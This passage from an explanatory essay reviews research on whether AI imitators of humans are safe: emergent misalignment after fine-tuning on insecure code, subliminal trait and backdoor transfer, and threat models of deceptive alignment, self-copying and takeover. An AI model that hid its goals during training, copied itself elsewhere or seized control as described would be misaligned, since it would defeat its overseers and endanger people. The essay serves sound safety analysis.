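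If an imitator already has the ability, reward training works rather like lowering the temperature, except that it favours the highest-scoring answer, however rare, rather than the most common one. It can therefore bring out a proof that the imitator would write one time in a thousand, or a teacher who says nothing. Cohen and Hutter's argument that their pessimistic agent would outperform people also depends on the agent pursuing reward.

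### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that teaching a language model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

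Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In other runs, they used bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

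Fine-tuning on *correct* answers did not have this effect, so the content of the examples mattered. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, made the same comparison in four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated how well aligned the answers were from 0 to 100, with 100 the best.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
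|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did no harm to the two GPT models but lowered the scores of the two Qwen models by 11 and 5 points, so fine-tuning itself probably caused part of the damage to the Qwen models. An average score also doesn't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned behaviour by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. According to the same paper, other researchers found no effect in a smaller Qwen model.

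Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and thirteen sets of harmful examples. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no emergent misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. The measured rate also depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as bad.

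#### Who would write such code?

To explain the misalignment, Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o and found patterns of activity that grew stronger after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training it to write bad code strengthens the characters who would write such code, along with their other habits.

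Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that adding a KL term to a network's training could limit its misbehavior to the narrow kind it was shown. Without that term, general misalignment was the easier solution because it fitted the training examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

Suppose one model of the mentor predicts that she writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, and another predicts that she is malicious in everything. Their predictions could be identical on coding requests, with a KL divergence of zero, and completely different on other questions. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed would keep both models and query the mentor when their predictions differed. A fine-tuned network has to answer by itself, on questions unlike any in its fine-tuning data. The guarantees for behaviour cloning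 don't cover this case, because they concern situations like those in the recordings.

This account is plausible, but Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. Other researchers point to the intentions that the examples imply, or to properties of the training process. The format of the examples also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written stories about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same material did. This may be because a story only describes a villain, while an answer to a user shows the model how it should act.

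### Examples that look safe

These experiments show that a single fault in a mentor's work may spread to other parts of an imitator's behavior. A company might accept that its administrator is careless about passwords because she is careful with everything else, but it can't assume that an imitator trained on her work will be careless only about passwords. The experiments don't show that a safe mentor can produce a dangerous imitator, because the models learned from insecure code, which was already unsafe.

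Designers also can't count on noticing the fault. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The model became mildly misaligned when only a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, though with code the share of bad examples had to reach three quarters. With only 5% bad examples, the tests detected no misalignment, but the toxic persona was already more active than before.

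Even harmless data written by people made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and led it to give some misaligned answers after five to ten steps of training. Because the two problems appeared together, they look more like general damage from training than something the model learned from the data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a small research model misaligned.

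Designers could test the imitator as well as its examples, but their tests may miss the situations in which the imitator misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned in standard tests whatever the proportions of the mixture. But it gave misaligned answers when instructions at the start of the conversation mentioned coding, and did so more often when insecure code made up a larger share of its training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern. A designer who tested these models only on general questions might have concluded that the good examples had offset the effect of the insecure code.

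Wang and colleagues quickly reversed the original effect. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were still misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were. But they tested the model on their general questions, so the result doesn't rule out misbehaviour that needs a particular trigger.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason for caution about repairs. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples and then seemed to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment still occurred, but even a superficial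 feature of the data, such as length, can evidently change how firmly a model learns a behavior.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a language model can acquire a trait from examples that a person would find nothing wrong with. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one language model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, then ask the student about subjects related to the trait. The student may come to prefer cats even when the teacher's answers consist entirely of numbers, with any explicit reference to cats filtered out.

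Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student started from the same model, and failed between models with different random starting weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if two networks start out the same, under certain conditions a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. The student then becomes more like the teacher on other subjects too.

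*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar shift from the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect comes from a few words or symbols, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

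A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students under varied settings and compared them with students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student started from the same model, the student's preference for the teacher's preferred animal exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, the student exceeded every comparison student in 19% of runs, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Transfer was typically weak in this second case, but the largest increase was 61.1 points.

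Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared about as often, 40–92% of the original transfer remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A statistical check could therefore detect some differences between teachers, but someone would need to know which differences matter.

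A fondness for cats is harmless, but in other work cited by *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the same process passed on backdoors, or hidden triggers for particular behaviour.

Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment undermine different assumptions. A model with emergent misalignment extends a narrow fault into behaviour that its examples never showed. A student that learns subliminally also departs from its examples, but it does so by becoming more like its teacher. A teacher with no bad traits would have none to pass on this way. Subliminal learning therefore undermines the idea that designers can make imitation safe by checking only the recordings, without knowing whether the mentor behaves well elsewhere.

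A human mentor doesn't share starting weights with a neural network, so the strongest form of this effect doesn't apply to her. The effect is more relevant to the proposal to imitate, over repeated rounds, a mentor working with copies of her imitator. Those copies would supply many of the examples, and each new imitator might well start from the same base model. If an early version picked up a bad trait, later versions could inherit it from work in which the mentor found nothing to correct.

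## The dispute over whether an advanced imitator of humans could be dangerous

Imitators can pick up faults that nobody meant to teach them, so a much more capable imitator might have much worse faults. Cohen and Hutter conclude in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) that an advanced imitator of humans very likely would not wipe out humanity.

Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that an AI that gained total control over humanity and then accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts extinction has to show with great care that every step is plausible.

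Leike and colleagues had written in 2018 that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour "sufficiently well" should be aligned too. To imitate people sufficiently well, the agent has to match them in every situation where it could do enormous harm, including situations missing from its training data. If it matches them exactly except in one situation in a billion, where it gives the human action a probability of only e⁻²⁰, its average loss rises by about 0.00000002 nats, and there is a 90% chance that the situation never comes up in 100 million training examples. An observer could easily tell the imitator from a person once it began to seize power, but training can't correct the difference before it appears.

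The argument also assumes that the people being imitated are unwilling to wipe out humanity, that their behaviour in ordinary positions is a good guide to what they would do with far more power, and that the developers trained the system only to imitate. Even if all this is true, the conclusion covers only extinction. A perfect copy of an administrator could still lose a company's data, as she might herself.

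Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on six arguments for the opposite conclusion, which they restate in numbered steps. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator acquires a goal and takes control of the whole.

### A planner inside the predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed "oracles", hypothetical superintelligent AIs that only answer questions. He argued that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, contrary to the common suggestion that it would need none. Someone who tells you the time may not feel that he is pursuing a goal, but he wanted to answer, and he looked at a watch he had bought. An oracle would likewise have to choose what information to gather and which methods to try. Yudkowsky thought that any process that could do this at a superintelligent level would be dangerous unless it shared human values.

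Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitators in their Attention Director Argument. To predict people very accurately, an imitator may need a part that decides what to pay attention to, with accuracy as its goal. This part would seek control over humanity and its resources, because such control would help with most goals.

Their reply concerns what the attention director would believe about its own actions. It could assume that they affect only the calculation of the next prediction, or that they also affect the world outside the computer. Both assumptions fit its experience, because engineers design computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it produces an output. The first assumption is simpler, so Occam's razor favours it. It remains simpler even though an imitator has to know a lot about Earth, which includes the computer, to predict people. To compare its options,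 a planner also has to represent the results of actions it will not take, which a description of the world as it is does not include. Connecting the options to the right place in a model of Earth takes extra information.

This is a good reply for a sealed predictor. No evidence counts against the more complicated assumption, so it keeps a small weight, but the attention director has little to gain by acting on it, because a prediction can't be better than perfect and is due almost at once. The reply is weaker for a system that searches the web or runs programs before it answers, because the system's intermediate choices have visible effects outside it. The reply also fails if designers score accuracy over a long period, because an imitator rewarded for its total accuracy over a year could gain by making people easier to predict.

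In a 2023 Twitter post that Cohen and Hutter quote, Yudkowsky wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. Their Rational Subroutine Argument adds the claim that the part with this ability will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

They answer that predicting people requires only human planning, which is a bit lazy and wouldn't use every resource within reach. A planner also only outputs a plan. If an imitator works out how someone with an email account and a bank account would get computers manufactured, no computers get made until something sends the emails. The calculation would carry out its own plan only if the plan consisted of changes to the computer's own memory, and predicting a person doesn't require such plans.

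This addresses the step that Cohen and Hutter added. In the sentence they quote, Yudkowsky claims only that the ability exists, which they don't deny. Developers who later train the imitator for reward could use that ability for other purposes.

### An AI that takes itself for a villain

The Character Destiny Argument comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). An AI in training reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power and make paperclips. The AI in training sees that its circumstances match Clippy's, so it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It begins to favour actions that Clippy would take and counts them as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1% and keeps climbing until the AI hacks into another computer and copies itself there.

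Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has no reason to interpret human writing as the work of a superintelligence early in its life, unless someone deliberately starts a story about one. Even then, the imitator would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so their characters' plans would not work, even if someone connected the story to the internet.

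The developers of the AI in the story trained it for reward as well as imitation, and it acts on a remote possibility because it assigns that possibility an astronomical reward. Without reward, there is a mathematical reason to doubt the spiral. Suppose a Bayesian predictor assigns a 0.1% probability to the author of a text being a villain, and it writes each new sentence by sampling from its own predictions. A villainous sentence raises that probability and an ordinary one lowers it, but on average it stays at exactly 0.1%. The risk therefore doesn't grow by itself as the text gets longer, and only about one run in a thousand ends with a villain. That would still be about a thousand villains in a million conversations.

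The reply also depends on the training text being written by humans. An imitator that learns partly from the work of capable AIs may have better plans to copy. And a small amount of narrow training can make a villainous character much more likely, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

### The simplest account of human planning

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible program trained to imitate human decisions should learn roughly the process behind them, including planning, but probably not the exact process. For example, a person may plan only for a limited future or want only a limited amount of something, and the imitator may learn a version without the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small errors might be harmless and that designers could restrict the imitator to models that don't plan.

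Cohen and Hutter call their version the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". If some human actions look optimal, the imitator may pursue X optimally in similar situations. The optimal way to ensure X is typically to take control of everyone first.

They reply that nobody has ever acted optimally in that sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is still easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the wording is right. A predictor also has to explain all its data together, and a hypothesis that people act like people except in a few contexts, where they act optimally, would be cumbersome.

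This is convincing against the rewritten argument. Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a planner that differs from a person in only one respect. The data can rule out this planner only if they include choices where that difference matters. Suppose a greenhouse manager often has the chance to give up this year's profit for a much larger one in fifty years. She declines 90% of the time, and a planner with no time limit would decline 10% of the time. Ten refusals in a row multiply the odds in favour of the time-limited planner by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so a good imitator would soon learn the limit.

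Cohen had made a broader version of this point to Krueger online. Cohen argued that if people were ruthless planners, they would have taken over the world or done something similarly drastic, so an imitator should immediately discard that hypothesis. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a ruthless planner with a greenhouse manager's abilities would expect to fail at taking over the world and so wouldn't try. It would be ruthless in smaller ways, such as lying whenever that helped it, and the data would be evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that they recorded opportunities to do such things.

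Krueger added that he was thinking of neural networks rather than Bayesian predictors. A network might suddenly learn that people plan, and only later learn the limits and habits that make their planning human. It could be dangerous in between. But a network that only makes predictions during training can do little harm in that period, unless its developers stop training too early or the unfinished planner somehow survives the rest of training.

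One reader in the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggested a more exact test, in which an imitation is good enough if a second program can't tell the imitator's actions from the person's. If the person could seize the AI laboratory by force but never does, the second program wouldn't need to be very capable to recognise an armed takeover as something the person wouldn't do. For subtler takeovers, it might need to see the imitator's internal workings and be at least as capable as the imitator. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal second program in time.

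### Broadcasts from another universe

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns predictors that consider a very wide range of explanations for their data. In Cohen and Hutter's account, one such explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data. The beings suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them. They randomly choose a world that is important and easy to exploit, and broadcast what a predictor there might be observing. If the broadcast happens to match the real data, the predictor gives weight to the explanation that the beings are the source. At a well-chosen moment, they broadcast a "mistake". The predictor repeats it, which leads to an AI in our world taking control on the beings' behalf.

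Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be the source of all his experience. They note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

Its main weakness is that it relies on luck, and a full explanation has to specify which world the beings picked and which place within it. Christiano started from the fact that the ordinary explanation is also complex, because it has to specify where on Earth the data come from. But the beings' explanation has to specify this too. Cohen and Hutter suggest a third explanation, in which the data come from an important and exploitable world picked at random, with no beings to pick it. They claim that leaving out the beings makes their explanation much simpler. Otherwise, they add, we should believe that something like a demon is broadcasting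 our own lives.

Suppose it takes D bits to describe the important and exploitable worlds directly, and B bits to describe a universe whose inhabitants would choose among them. The inhabitants get about a billionth of the weight of the third explanation if D is 30 bits smaller than B, and about a billion times its weight if D is 30 bits larger. Cohen and Hutter are confident that D is smaller, but nobody has calculated either number. As Christiano said in the dispute over inner alignment, a short program can generate something that takes much longer to describe directly, so D could be larger.

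A later thread, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, discussed another requirement, that the beings understand such a predictor well enough to manipulate it without having the computing power to use one. One participant doubted that this was possible. Another replied that such gaps between understanding and computing power are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

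The argument is most worrying for an idealised predictor that nobody can run. A known defence, in theory, is to use an imitator that acts only where its models of the mentor agree. It would ask her before repeating the "mistake", provided the true model was still among those models.

### A planner that waits for training to end

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, a problem similar to that of the treacherous models in the dispute over inner alignment. In the version that Cohen and Hutter answer, a network trained to imitate people contains a planner with its own goal. The planner detects that it is in training and imitates people so that the training algorithm will not adjust its parameters. Once developers deploy the network, the planner pursues its goal.

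The 2019 paper claims only that this could happen, and its examples concern reinforcement learners. Hubinger and others believe the conclusion also applies to imitators, so Cohen and Hutter constructed a version of the argument for that case.

They doubt that the planner would have the necessary beliefs. Training favours a planner only if it improves the prediction at hand, and it can do that without believing that the world continues after the next adjustment or that it is itself a program on Earth. This is a gap in the argument, but it may be fairly small for a network that imitates AI researchers, because such a network must already know how training works and would only have to apply this knowledge to itself.

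Cohen and Hutter also argue that the planner would not survive training. Some part of the network must calculate what a person would do, and the planner's only useful job is to approve the result. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always approves, and use its parameters to improve the predictions. The planner can't prevent this, because its only choices are to approve or not. If it doesn't approve, the prediction gets worse and the algorithm changes the planner; if it does, it has no other choice it can use to control how training changes it. Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to decay even if the two parts share parameters, just as a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording will gradually lose the ability to name artists if its training stops including recordings.

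But training can also leave an idle part of a network almost unchanged. Suppose the output is a mixture, with a weight of 0.999999 on the human action and 0.000001 on the planner's own plan. Training then adjusts the part that produces the plan about a million times less than it would if that part had full control. The planner could last a long time, unless the training method shrinks idle parameters or the network uses them for other tasks. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, mixing in good examples likewise failed to remove bad behaviour that appeared only in coding contexts. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

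Their case is stronger on how the planner would arise. A planner that merely approves predictions doesn't improve them, so training doesn't favour building one. On Krueger's argument, it could develop from the planning machinery that an imitator of people needs anyway. That machinery would have to acquire a lasting goal and understand its own situation before further training made it a faithful copy of human planning. Nobody has shown that this is likely or ruled it out.

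### Power that nobody has had

The main argument has also drawn objections that don't involve a hidden planner. In a 2024 forum discussion of the preprint by Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the argument was weak. He argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they could. He thought some would certainly subjugate everyone else. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because he doubted they would become that powerful, and he considered their lack of power a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

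Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that a good imitator would not seek world domination, because people gain less and less from extra wealth and usually acquire power gradually. Barnett disagreed with this view of people, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to acquire ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could do so unpunished.

Barnett's objection greatly weakens the claim that a takeover would be out of character. It weakens less the claim that few people would accept extinction, and Barnett is also fairly confident that this second claim is true. An imitator with overwhelming power might therefore become a tyrant but would probably leave people alive. This outcome is consistent with the paper's title, though permanent tyranny would still be a catastrophe.

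Imitators may be dangerous even if "very few" people would wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion that some extremists want mass death, and that people could build imitators of them. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models, and that leading models imitate the majority. But an exact imitation of the public includes its rare members. If one person in a million would wipe out humanity given the means, and a million copies with the means each imitate a person picked at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy will try. Nearly everyone would refuse, so designers could reduce this risk by having each copy take the most common action, as the low-temperature chess networks did.

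### Many fast copies

Human-like behaviour may also have different effects when a program produces it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI on almost all kinds of written text, not on one person's behaviour. The resulting AI could know more than any individual and search and plan faster. People who work together communicate slowly, and their differences make coordination hard. An imitator that copied itself might avoid these problems, and that alone might let it exceed human abilities.

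In an earlier online discussion, Cohen had treated speed and numbers as advantages. He asked whether imitators could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Developers would record a household of cooperative people working at a computer, train a program to predict their keystrokes, and run many fast copies of it. He thought a thousand copies might be enough, and was fairly sure seven billion would be, roughly one to monitor each person. He expected controlling them to resemble keeping order among many humans, which societies have managed before.

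Other participants were less confident. Copies that work much faster than people would see things that the household never saw, and they might realise that they were programs. An accurate imitation would then do whatever those people would do if they discovered they were programs, and nobody has recorded how people react to that. Copies that managed other copies might also develop ambitions, as human managers sometimes do. Cohen replied that these problems were minor compared with the usual risks from AI, and that well-adjusted people would not kill everyone however strange their situation became. That is plausible, but it relies on a guess about human character, not on recorded behaviour.

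The participants also disagreed about how much harder a safe imitator would be to build than a reward-seeker. One argued that a safe imitator must model people in detail, including their values and quirks, while a reward-seeker can ignore whatever its task doesn't require. Reckless developers might therefore build something dangerous before careful ones could finish a safe imitator. Cohen thought the difference was small, because an AI could hardly take over the world without a good model of how people would resist.

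### Which systems the argument covers

Cohen and Hutter defend only imitators. They think extinction is likely, under plausible conditions, if someone runs a sufficiently competent AI that plans over the long term. They advise regulators to restrict such agents but not to apply the same rules to imitators.

The leading language models of 2026 are not pure imitators, because their developers train them further for reward, in some cases without the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues studied. The argument therefore applies to a base model before reward training, but not to the assistant that developers build from it. It also applies to car and robot controllers trained by imitation, which are far too limited to threaten humanity.

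Fine-tuning a model on written examples is still imitation, but if another AI wrote the examples, the model is not imitating a human. The argument then depends on how that AI behaves. According to Cohen and colleagues, developers have not trained any state-of-the-art language model with the safeguards of the formal imitator.

An advanced imitator might also be hard to keep purely imitative. A person who spends a year on a research project learns things that nobody knew at the start. An imitator with fixed parameters can keep notes, but to match her it may need to change its parameters as it works. Its developers could train it on new recordings of people, but these may not contain what the project has discovered. If they let it learn from whatever succeeds, they are again training it for reward rather than imitation.

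Anyone who has a base model's parameters and enough computing power can train it further for reward, which complicates the advice to regulators. A rule that treated imitators leniently would have to cover what people did with them after release.
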